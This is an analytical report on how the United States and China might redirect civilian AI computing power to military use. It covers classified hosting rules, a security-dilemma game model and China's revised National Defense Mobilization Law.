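# Military Claims on National Computing Power and Their Effect on Civilian AI Investment

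## What does it mean to redirect computing power to military ends?

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to run artificial intelligence (AI) calculations. It consists of specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity they use. Companies build most of it for civilian customers, who use it for chatbots, programming tools and research. Armed forces can use the same equipment to sift intercepted messages, plan operations or choose targets, which makes compute a dual-use technology. The United States and China are the main rivals in this field, and no international agreement limits how much compute either country may give to its armed forces.

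*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US gross domestic product. Military pressure could shrink this civilian investment, enlarge it, or change its form. Investment would shrink if armed forces took chips and power that companies would otherwise have used, which economists call crowding out. It would grow if defense contracts or fear of a rival drew in money that would not have come otherwise (crowding in). Or the total might barely change while companies built different things, such as sealed sites for government customers instead of sites open to everyone. The effect depends largely on how a military gets its compute.

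### Chips, data centers and power

AI chips are high-end processors designed for data centers, and for AI work in particular. Many descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images and researchers began using to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A large AI system needs thousands of these chips, wired together into a cluster that works as a single machine. The data center supplies power, cooling and network links.

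OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025. It used more than 200 megawatts, or roughly two kilowatts per chip. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, though the first phase at Abilene took 13. In their financial model of a 100-megawatt data center, a one-year delay costs the owner about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. A late power connection is therefore worse for a company than expensive power, and anybody who gets power ahead of their turn imposes a cost on the companies they delay.

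Developers use chips in two phases. In training, the chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. This is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. After training, in the phase engineers call deployment or inference, the chips use the finished weights to answer users' questions. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a company may run many copies of the model at once to serve millions of people.

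Training a model and running it put different demands on a military. Training needs a large cluster for a limited period, and a military that buys a finished commercial model can skip it. Running a model needs chips for as long as anyone is using it, and if the queries are classified, those chips have to be in a facility cleared to handle them.

The same chip can do civilian or military work. It multiplies and adds numbers, and the model's weights and input determine whether the result is a recipe or a list of suspected missile sites. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported in May that Claude, a model Anthropic sells to the public, was already in use on classified American networks as part of Maven, a military software toolkit from the contractor Palantir. Maven helps military personnel choose battlefield targets, but the Pentagon has not explained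 precisely how it used AI to find targets in Iran or elsewhere. By September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

The hardware overlaps just as closely. The newest versions of ChatGPT need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, the same family used at the Abilene site. American spy agencies were short of these chips in the spring of 2026. The shortage kept the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from testing or using those versions on their classified networks, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

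Some specialized military AI runs on little compute, as Sastry and colleagues note, so the competition for data centers mostly concerns large general-purpose models. Users compete for chips because a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another, and whoever controls the building can keep other users out. This distinguishes chips from the other ingredients of AI, such as trained models, which can be copied without taking them from the original owner.

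### Five channels

A government that wants more compute for its armed forces can get it in five ways, and most governments would combine several.

- Buying capacity on the market: in May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request, which Congress still had to fund, for advanced chips for the spy agencies.
- Legal priority over other customers: under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can place a rated order, which a supplier must fill ahead of ordinary customers' orders.
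- Requisition: China's national defense mobilization laws provide for turning civilian resources to military use in war or emergency.
- Building government-owned sites: the Pentagon has proposed AI Arsenal, a $29.5 billion program of data centers and chips that the government itself would own.
- Steering land or power to military users: the US Army is offering land at nine of its bases for data centers that bring their own power plants.

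The channels differ in how free the supplier is to refuse the government's terms. A company selling on the open market can refuse them, as Anthropic did when the Defense Department demanded the right to "any lawful use" of its technology, though Anthropic lost government business as a result. A company facing a rated order or a requisition has much less freedom to refuse.

The Army's offer of land could leave civilian customers with more compute than before, depending on who rents the finished data centers. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a solicitation for commercial data centers on long leases. Private builders would take over the military land and would have to add new generation, because the Army will not consider a proposal for a data center without a power plant. The government can also use a military argument to protect private capacity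 in court. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that when a lawsuit accused AI data centers in Mississippi of operating illegally and polluting the surrounding area, the Justice Department answered that national security required them.

### Diversion and displacement

Military use can leave civilians with less compute in two ways. Diversion moves existing compute from civilian to military work. If the government took control of half the chips at Abilene, OpenAI's customers would notice within the hour. Displacement means that military buyers take new chips, sites or power that civilian buyers would otherwise have had. Existing services continue, but a company waits longer for a delivery or builds a smaller cluster than it had planned, and outsiders may never learn why.

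The choice of channel does not determine whether the military displaces other buyers or diverts existing capacity. A rated order for chips that Nvidia has yet to ship would displace other buyers, while a rated order for computing time in a running data center would divert existing capacity. Even an ordinary purchase diverts capacity if the Pentagon outbids a civilian tenant for space already in operation.

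Displacement also depends on whether suppliers can produce more. If they can, a military order adds to total output without displacing other buyers. In 2026 they could not easily do so, because the AI industry was struggling to meet demand for top-tier chips, and Anthropic at times rationed access to Claude during peak hours. Under those conditions, a large new buyer probably delays other buyers' orders. But the spy agencies' $9 billion equals only about 1.3 percent of what the big American technology companies are spending this year, so even if every dollar displaced a civilian dollar, the national total would barely change. The effect could still be large for one type of chip in one quarter.

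### Why a commercial data center cannot simply change sides

Conversion time is the time it takes to put a civilian data center to military work. It includes security clearance of the site, which for classified work can make diversion slow even though the chips are already running.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the American rules for outside cloud companies. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts information from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, into Impact Levels and sets hardware conditions for each.

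| Impact Level | Information | Where it may run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity unclassified data | Ordinary commercial clouds, over the internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, including data that directly supports military operations | Commercial or government clouds with strong virtual separation between customers |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | Clouds reserved for the federal government |
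| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Separate hardware in buildings approved for classified work |

Officials also speak of a Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems, which DISA's guide does not cover.

The requirements increase most sharply at Level 6. A provider must first have a government contract, because only a contract generates the paperwork security officials need to clear the building. A company therefore cannot get an ordinary data center approved in advance unless it already has a cleared facility through other classified contracts. The hardware must form a closed, self-contained system, physically separate from the machines that serve the public, and users reach it through private connections to the department's secret network. The people who manage the service, including top corporate management, need security clearances. Maintenance workers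 and janitors need a background investigation or an escort.

None of this requires different technology, since DISA expects the classified version to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service. But the provider has to duplicate everything around the chips.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, estimates that a defense contractor needs more than three years to get into classified facilities by the traditional route, counting construction, accreditation, equipment and network approvals. AWS sells a faster alternative, so it has a reason to make the traditional route look slow. Its figure also applies to contractors setting up from scratch, rather than to the owner of a working data center converting part of it. Still, the estimate suggests a wait of years, where a commercial customer would expect weeks. The report on the spy agencies' chips, which draws on officials and experts,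 gives no number but reaches a similar conclusion. It says that companies cannot quickly upgrade commercial data centers for classified work, and that the agencies would face a significant delay even if they already had the money.

Existing classified buildings are also a problem, because many predate Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. When the Department of Energy planned an interim classified data center in 2025, it found that the site's existing computing buildings lacked the electrical capacity, cooling and space for expected growth (*CX-034617*, 2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory is planning a high-performance computing building to the government's standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence, so the building will not need to be converted later.

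The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) covers a plan by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the contractor Leidos to put CoreWeave's platform inside secure government facilities. It describes the constraint as clearance rather than chips. That is compatible with the spy agencies' complaint of a chip shortage two months earlier. The agencies were short of advanced chips in places where they could legally use them, partly because they had not budgeted in earlier years for buildings that could hold the chips. CoreWeave already had more than a gigawatt of active power, and the classified share of it will be tiny. As of July, the two companies had not signed definitive agreements.

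A government at war might move faster. The Pentagon's chief information officer can already waive the rule that a cloud service must be authorized before the department awards a contract, and officials could presumably accept other risks in an emergency. But even with waivers, workers would still have to lay separate cables and install cooling. These rules are American, so they are of little use for estimating how long conversion would take in China.

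### What can run on unclassified systems

The vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, according to a person familiar with uses at OpenAI cited in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI sells to this market and benefits if it is large, but GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, did have 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026. The platform operates at Level 5, which means users may enter controlled unclassified information but nothing classified.

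Unclassified military work can be substantial. According to department testimony reported by Military Times (2026), nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a task that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, but DISA allows data in direct support of military operations at Level 4, where the hardware may in some cases also serve commercial customers. At Level 5, the cloud must be reserved for government, so even an Army personnel office using GenAI.mil needs capacity separate from the public's.

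Intelligence agencies can also work on certain problems on their unclassified networks, using the same commercial data centers as everyone else. Former officials warn that this could expose classified information, because an analyst's questions can reveal what the agency knows.

Training may be the largest exception to the conversion problem. A company can train a model for commercial reasons in an ordinary data center, on data that is not secret, and then install a copy on a classified network. In May 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with eight companies to deploy commercial AI on Secret and higher networks. Training, the most expensive step, can thus take place on civilian compute without changing the building or taking chips from customers. Only the machines that run the finished model on secret material have to be in a secure facility.

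## Why would one state's military use of computing power push another to follow?

Two states can arm against each other even when neither wants a fight, which political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how a state that tries to make itself safer often makes other states less safe, with no world government to enforce promises between them. A household can put bars on its windows without threatening its neighbors, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever the British intended.

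A government might assign chips to air defense or to reading intercepted messages only to defend itself, but its rival may see that the same chips could also help plan an attack.

Jervis found this reasoning in a 1903 British army memo about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it alone built a line, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memo recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

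### A two-state game

Suppose two states, X and Y, each own 100 units of compute. Each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to give 10 percent or 40 percent to its armed forces. Every unit left for civilian work is worth one point to the state that owns it. A state that gives 40 percent while its rival gives 10 percent also gains a military advantage worth A points, and the rival loses A points. If both make the same choice, neither has an advantage. The numbers are invented for illustration.

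| X's military share | Y's military share | Points for X, Y | If A = 50 | If A = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90, 90 | 90, 90 | 90, 90 |
| 40% | 10% | 60 + A, 90 − A | 110, 40 | 80, 70 |
| 10% | 40% | 90 − A, 60 + A | 40, 110 | 70, 80 |
| 40% | 40% | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |

If Y stays low, X gets 60 + A by going high and 90 by staying low. If Y goes high, X gets 60 by going high and 90 − A by staying low. In both cases, going high is better for X exactly when A is more than 30, so X does not have to guess what Y will do.

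With A at 50, both states therefore go high and get 60 points each, although both would prefer the 90 they would get if both stayed low. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With A at 20, a state that goes high alone gets 80 points, which is less than the 90 it gets when both stay low. If its rival goes high, a state gets 70 points by staying low and only 60 by following, so one state's military use of compute gives the other no reason to follow.

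The threshold of 30 is the value of the civilian computing that a state gives up, so it rises if civilian compute becomes more valuable. Jervis makes the same point about weapons, arguing that the security dilemma weakens when pressing domestic needs make arming a greater sacrifice. A boom in commercial AI should therefore make diverting compute to military use less attractive, unless the military value of a chip rises just as fast.

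The gain and the loss need not be equal, however. Suppose a state gains only 20 points by going high alone but loses 50 by being caught behind. If both states stay low, each gets 90, and neither can do better by cheating, because going high alone yields 80. But a state that stays low while its rival goes high gets only 40. This is the Stag Hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together, but who may each run off after a rabbit for fear that the others will. With these numbers, X should go high if it thinks the chance that Y will is more than one in three. Neither state wants to exploit the other here, but suspicion alone can push both to 40 percent.

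Restraint is easier if the states choose again every year. With A again at 50, suppose X announces that it will stay low until Y goes high, and will then go high permanently. Y gains 20 points in the year it cheats and loses 30 in every later year. Y benefits from cheating only if it is so impatient that it values each year's points at less than 40 percent of the previous year's. Two reasonably patient states could stay at 10 percent without a treaty, but only if each could see what the other was doing.

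The game also assumes two states of the same size, but the United States has far more computing power than China. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, cites 2025 estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent. At those levels, a low military share of 10 percent would give the American military 7.5 percent of the world's capacity, while a high share of 40 percent would give the Chinese military only 6 percent. If military advantage depends on absolute amounts, Chinese leaders would have reason to worry before the United States diverted anything, and American leaders would have less reason to match a Chinese diversion.

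### When civilian and military compute look alike

A state can respond only to what it can see. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) defines distinguishability as how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how engineers develop it, where and how a state deploys it, and how fast a state can convert it from one use to the other. Warships had big guns and heavy armor that merchant ships lacked, so the naval powers of the 1920s could limit them without sending inspectors. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are much harder to tell apart. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also produce material for a bomb, and the US State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most developed peaceful nuclear programs would be the closest to having a bomb.

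Latency is the capacity to field military forces later. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be about as hard to distinguish from its civilian counterpart as any technology they studied. They also expect armies and economies to use AI so widely that governments will not want foreign inspectors near it, which would make treaties harder to achieve.

*The GPT Dilemma*, by Hickey (2024) of OpenAI, applies distinguishability to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It rates how well an outsider could tell civilian from military purposes at each stage of building and using a model. Military hardware rates high, compute low to medium, training data low, and algorithms very low. Satellites and sensors might detect the electricity use and heat of a large training run, but they could not show whether the finished model was meant for hospitals or for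 an army.

Even if a state knew a model's purpose, that purpose might soon change. Developers can fine-tune a finished model, or train it further on a small specialized dataset, for far less than the original training cost. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could be adapted for battlefield triage. Hickey contrasts this with Aegis, an American missile defense system. By his account, Vladimir Putin supported deploying Aegis in the Black Sea in 2009 because the system would do little against Russian missiles. Its technical limits made it easier to believe the American explanation that it was there because of Iran, whereas a general-purpose model has few limits that could offer similar reassurance.

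A rival's civilian data centers therefore count as latent military strength, even if its military has never used them. How much they should count is less clear, since chips are further from being a weapon than enriched uranium is. Hickey calls inputs such as compute the least distinguishable part of AI but also the least threatening, because someone still has to turn them into models, then into working systems, and usually connect those systems to weapons.

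### Building instead of diverting

In the game so far, a worried state can respond only by diverting computing power to military use. If civilian data centers can be converted to that use quickly, building more of them may be a better response.

Let c be the share of civilian compute that a state could convert to military use after the first warning of a war, in time to matter. The state's usable military strength is its military compute plus c times its civilian compute. A state with 100 units that stays low has a strength of 10 + 90c, and one that goes high has 40 + 60c. If nothing can be converted (c = 0), going high adds 30 units of strength. If half can be converted, it adds 15. If everything can, both choices give 100, and diverting compute in peacetime adds no strength. If the advantage A shrinks in the same proportion, an A of 50 falls to the threshold of 30 when c reaches 0.4, and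 neither state gains by going high when c is above 0.4.

But a high c also makes the rival's total capacity more worrying. If c is 0.5 for both sides and the rival builds 20 new units of civilian compute, it gains 10 units of usable strength. The first state can match this by moving 20 existing units to military work, which adds only 10 because half of each unit already counted. It can also match it by building 20 civilian units of its own. Moving existing units leaves civilian users with 20 fewer, while building new ones gives them 20 more.

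The relative effect of diversion and new civilian building depends heavily on c. At c = 0.8, gaining 10 units of strength takes 50 units of diversion or 12.5 units of new civilian building. At c = 0.2, it takes 12.5 units of diversion or 50 units of new building. When c is high, fear of a rival could therefore lead a government to speed up construction of civilian data centers and leave the existing ones alone.

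Which response is rational depends on how fast the state can convert its compute and on how soon it expects a conflict.

| | Conflict may be near | Conflict is years away |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow conversion** | Divert now, if the advantage exceeds the civilian loss | Build dedicated military sites |
| **Fast conversion** | Keep civilian use going and prepare to convert on warning | Build more civilian capacity |

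Building new computing capacity takes too long to help in a war expected next spring. It also requires suppliers who can deliver more chips and power. When they cannot, dedicated military sites take supplies that civilian buyers would have had, and a government that encourages civilian building mainly changes which company gets the chips. Paying customers do cover much of the cost of civilian building, which is a large advantage for a treasury.

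A state can also wait if falling behind for a while would not be disastrous. Jervis argues that states with this margin of safety need not match a rival's arms in peacetime, because they can mobilize just before a war or even after it starts. American officials disagreed about whether they had such a margin when they debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. A state that can quickly convert its data centers to military use has more of this margin, but it will be alarmed if a rival can do the same.

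No one has measured c for either country. In the United States it is probably high for training models and unclassified work, and low for classified work. China's mobilization law may raise the Chinese figure, but outsiders know much less about how conversion would work there.

That uneven knowledge could drive a competition by itself. Suppose two identical states each have 10 military and 90 civilian units of compute. Each knows from its own clearance backlogs that it could convert only 20 percent of its civilian compute, but fears that the other could convert 80 percent. Each would then put its own strength at 28 and its rival's at 82, and wrongly believe it was far behind. To close that perceived gap by diversion alone, a state would have to move 67.5 of its 90 civilian units to military use.

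### A model of the feedback

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, use system dynamics to map this kind of competition. The method traces how quantities raise or lower one another and looks for loops in which an effect alters its own cause. Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories. They start with a cabinet of AI chips, group cabinets into data centers, and add those up to a national total.

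One loop in their diagram runs inside a country. Growing use of AI exposes a shortage of chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. The shortage prompts investment, and the new capacity allows use to grow until the next shortage. Some inputs take longer to expand than others, so a country with plenty of chips can still stall because it lacks the electricity to run them. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then flattening as domestic resources run out, though foreign suppliers can postpone the flattening.

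Another feedback loop runs between rival countries. When one government sees the other country's growing AI power as a threat, it puts more electricity, water, workers and infrastructure into AI, and the other government responds in the same way. Either side may also try to degrade the other's resources.

A qualitative model like this can show the routes by which one state's build-up might affect another, where delays could cause trouble, and which inputs a government might try to change, but not how strong any of these effects are. Clancy and Naugle have not yet run a simulation, and their diagram has an arrow from the rival's compute to one's own but gives no way to tell whether A is 20 or 50.

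They also assume from the start that AI will become an instrument of national power and that strategic competition will follow, so the arms race in the diagram is not a finding. They make national power depend on a country's total compute, which amounts to setting c at 1, where building is the only response that works. For now, they leave out the trade-offs between AI and other uses of the same electricity and water. The model is more useful as a list of things to measure than as evidence that a race is under way.

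### Is there a race, and is it about compute?

Späth argues that most countries can get what they need from open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and which have lately caught up with the best closed models within three to six months. In his view, these countries are competing over the terms on which they depend on American or Chinese technology, so he objects to the idea of a single AI race among all countries. But he makes an exception for the United States and China, for which he writes that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" and coming second is a loss that compounds. His objection therefore doesn't undermine the two-state game as a description of these two countries, which matter most here.

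If rivals can copy a leading model within months, the first country to train it gains only a short lead. Having enough chips to run the models at scale would give a more durable advantage, and countries could compete for that advantage indefinitely. Chris Miller, who wrote the book *Chip War*, took a similar view in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from late 2024. He rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which was secret, narrow and limited in time, and preferred a comparison with the decades of broad technological competition with the Soviet Union.

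The choice of image affects what a state should do. A single decisive finish would make A enormous and leave no time afterward to punish a state that cheated. A contest that lasts for decades is closer to the repeated game, where restraint can survive, and it favors building over diversion. Späth asserts more than he demonstrates that Washington and Beijing face a decisive finish, and the long contest looks like the better description.

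Others doubt that military demand for compute is large enough to matter. During the 2026 American campaign against Iran, use of the Maven targeting system peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, according to Späth. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) That is roughly what 80,000 heavy civilian users consume, a tiny number for a service with millions of customers. Hickey adds that many military systems run on older chips and simpler software, because durability and reliability often matter more than speed in the field. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, told ChinaTalk that some applications that matter for security need little compute, and that China might already lead in one of them, computer vision.

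One reply is that demand may grow, because a military that relies on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) can run more of them with more chips. Heim told the same interviewer that ten times the compute is in effect ten times as many AI employees. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said that he loses sleep only over running out of compute, though his department was also asking Congress for a great deal of money to buy it. The other is that latent strength depends on what a rival could use in a war, which may be far more than it uses today.

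The objection is mostly right for now. Nothing in the Maven figure suggests that the United States is close to giving 40 percent of its compute to the military, or that the military would have a use for that much. Small military needs make large-scale diversion unlikely, but they are less reassuring about the total capacity a rival is building.

The last objection is that compute does not decide wars, because chips cannot make up for a shortage of fuel or shells. A model may predict a missile's path, as Hickey notes, but stopping the missile takes an interceptor with the right range. Späth thinks compute is becoming a foundation of military power, but also suggests that a fuel shortage in the Russian column outside Kyiv in 2022 may have been decisive for Ukraine's survival.

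Supporters of the compute view can point to speed. In tests, Späth reports, a targeting cell of 20 people using Maven matched the efficiency of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. These figures show that AI can save a great deal of staff work, but not that it brought victory. Aircraft and munitions still had to reach every target, and listing more targets does not mean choosing better ones. Compute probably makes other forces more effective, and helps less when those forces are weak.

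If so, the true A may well be below 30. But Jervis stresses that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual vulnerability. If both governments believe that A is 50 when it is really 20, both will go high, and each will get 60 points instead of 90.

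## How could China turn civilian computing power over to its military?

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of building its civilian and military economies so that each can draw on the other. Under this policy, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys from private technology companies as well as state arms makers, universities take on defense research, and planners design ports and telephone networks with military features. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s and became head of a new commission for it in 2017. Since about 2020, officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less often. They now tend to refer to an "integrated national strategic system", a term that also appears in Article 4 of the revised National Defense Mobilization Law.

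Much of this fusion works through contracts and subsidies, so a company can in principle decline to take part. The mobilization law, a rough counterpart of the US Defense Production Act, lets the state compel participation. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted a revised version on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. It was the first major revision since the law was passed in 2010, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

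### From survey to requisition

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, as adopted and printed in the People's Daily (人民日报), *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), defines mobilization as measures that turn economic and social strength into defense strength and allow a fast switch from peace to war. Much of the work comes before any war. Article 26 makes surveys of the country's "mobilization potential" part of the government's regular statistics, and anyone surveyed must supply true, complete and timely data. Officials then base mobilization plans on the survey results and a list of needs that the military submits.

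Such a survey could record how many AI chips each data center holds, who made them and how often they sit idle. That would take much of the guesswork out of a later requisition. However, the law lets the government choose the survey questions, and nothing in Article 26 is specific to computing.

Articles 27 to 31 require certain civilian projects and products to be built to meet military requirements. The State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission (which commands the armed forces) approve a catalogue of them. Military authorities submit their requirements for anything in the catalogue, and civilian officials must consult those authorities before approving the project. Builders should use military standards only where civilian ones are not good enough. Private investors in such projects qualify for policy support.

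If data centers are in the catalogue, this provision could shorten conversion time more than anything else in the law. A Chinese developer could build in the separate rooms, cables and cooling for classified work from the start, which would cost much less than adding them to a finished building.

Article 60 also obliges organizations in named sectors to take on defense support tasks and to train for them in peacetime, according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026). The sectors include telecommunications, network security, energy, transport and construction, but not cloud computing. However, China's three big state telecom companies also run some of its largest clouds, so Article 60 covers a good share of the country's computing through its owners. It is less certain whether the article covers private cloud companies such as Alibaba.

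The Standing Committee decides on general or partial mobilization, and the president then issues the order. Article 13 lets the committee act when sovereignty, unification, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are threatened. If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, Article 14 lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission take the necessary measures and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. A requisition of data centers could therefore begin before any vote in the legislature.

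After mobilization starts, Article 49 requires companies that supply military producers with energy, equipment, technology, data or software to serve those producers before other customers. The list is open-ended and would easily cover computing time. A weapons designer that rents chips from a commercial cloud could presumably get computing time before other customers, with no change to the building, staff or owner.

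Chapter 10 allows the state to take civilian property outright. Datenna's summary lists facilities, equipment, vehicles and premises, and mentions exemptions only for personal necessities and the assets of care institutions. The 2010 law provided only for requisition, and the new chapter adds expropriation. *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, explains that the state returns requisitioned property but takes ownership of expropriated property.

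This difference is smaller for AI chips than for land. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a two-year requisition uses up 40 percent of that life, even if the army returns the chip undamaged. By then the owner's competitors may also have moved to a newer generation of chips.

Compensation matters for the same reason. Article 49 promises it for "direct economic losses" to organizations that take on military research, production or repair work. A burned-out rack of chips would count as a direct loss. It is much less clear that a company could recover what it lost because customers left during the requisition or because it released a model a year late.

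### Does the law cover computing power?

The first 56 articles do not mention computing power or data centers, and neither does Datenna's list of the sectors in Article 60. The closest provisions are short clauses in Articles 7 and 8. Article 7 sets up a data service system and lets the state lawfully collect and use data closely related to mobilization. Article 8 promotes advanced technology in mobilization and the development of mobilization forces in "emerging fields." In the April draft, hosted by NPC Observer as *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), Article 7 only created the data system and Article 8 covered funding, so commentary written before the end of August may cite the wrong article.

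Chinese lawmakers name computing power explicitly when they want to. *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law promotes the construction of computing infrastructure. The table of contents in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026) shows that the current five-year plan has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

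*专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (Tong 佟, 2026) offers a semi-official reading of the revised National Defense Mobilization Law, based on interviews with two professors for a Chinese military newspaper. Xu Kui of the PLA's National Defense University counted AI among the emerging fields, along with space, cyberspace, biology and the oceans. Li Weihai, who heads the national security school at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that the new clauses extend mobilization from people, goods and money to data support, network protection and the scheduling of computing power. Scheduling means deciding which jobs run on which machines.

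Li's opinion does not have the force of law, but a military newspaper printed it less than a month after the law took effect. The opinion and the wide reach of Chapter 10 together make a strong case that the state could legally requisition a data center. The articles contain no special procedure for doing so, such as a rule on what happens to other customers' data on the same machines.

Datenna argues that Article 7 authorizes the state to collect data from any Chinese entity and removes any meaningful legal barrier between civilian companies and military data needs. That goes further than the text, a single sentence that limits collection to what the law allows and requires the state to keep the data secure. Datenna sells screening of Chinese companies for military links, so it benefits financially from alarm about them, but it is probably right that a Chinese company would find it very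 hard to refuse a request for data.

### Official reasons and critical readings

Xu explained the revision mostly as a routine legal update. The Communist Party began to reorganize the mobilization system in 2019, and in 2021 the legislature suspended parts of the old law while the reform went on. The revision makes the new arrangement permanent. Xu also said that changes in modern war had left gaps in the old rules, and that the new ones let the state gather resources quickly while setting strict limits on its power. In April, Xinhua's *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading* (2026) likewise presented the draft as an update of a law almost 16 years old.

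Critics see the law as preparation for a war over Taiwan. An official quoted in the Taipei Times linked it to Xi's "historic mission of national unification." Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, in *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources in Case of War* (2026), also linked it to Taiwan and considered the wider grounds for mobilization the key change. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, read the April draft as a way to ensure that AI developers and cybersecurity firms support mobilization efficiently. Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, compared the law with the Kremlin's improvisation after February 2022, when Russia took until 2023 to put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under state management; on this view, Beijing wants its rules in place before a war.

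The two accounts can be reconciled, because a government can use the same law to tidy up its mobilization system and prepare for a war. The critics are less convincing when they treat the broad powers as new. "Development interests" had been grounds for mobilization since at least 2020, when they appeared in Article 47 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020). Article 51 of that law already let the state expropriate property as well as requisition it.

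The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) judged that the revision would likely broaden China's power to requisition. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* reports that the institute expects Beijing to be able to invoke the law short of war, because it applies when national interests are under "direct threat." In the adopted text, that condition applies to the emergency route in Article 14. The ordinary route requires only a threat, which need not be direct.

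Domino Theory also quotes Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a Taiwanese security association and called the law a "blank check" that also covers foreign-owned companies in China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied that such critics make their living by exaggerating a China threat. It also told supporters of Taiwanese independence that a sword of Damocles hung over their heads.

Mobilization also takes more than legal power. China has about 70 percent of the world's capacity to make drones, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that its drone industry could meet only 60 percent of the country's wartime needs. Dong Fang Hong, a Beijing defense think tank, attributed most of the shortfall to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms. It argued that resources are not yet defense capabilities if the state cannot quickly find, organize and legally allocate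 them, and this is probably true of data centers too.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

In February 2022 the Chinese government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing. The program places data centers in the interior, where land and electricity are cheaper, and sends them work from the coastal cities. It has eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centers, including one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

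Local governments built more data centers than customers needed. Reuters reported in July 2025 that data centers were using only about 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, and that Beijing was planning a national network to sell the surplus. Two months earlier, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had set a target of linking the country's public computing centers under common standards by 2028. The utilization figure is more than a year old, and rising demand for AI has probably brought some of the idle capacity into use since.

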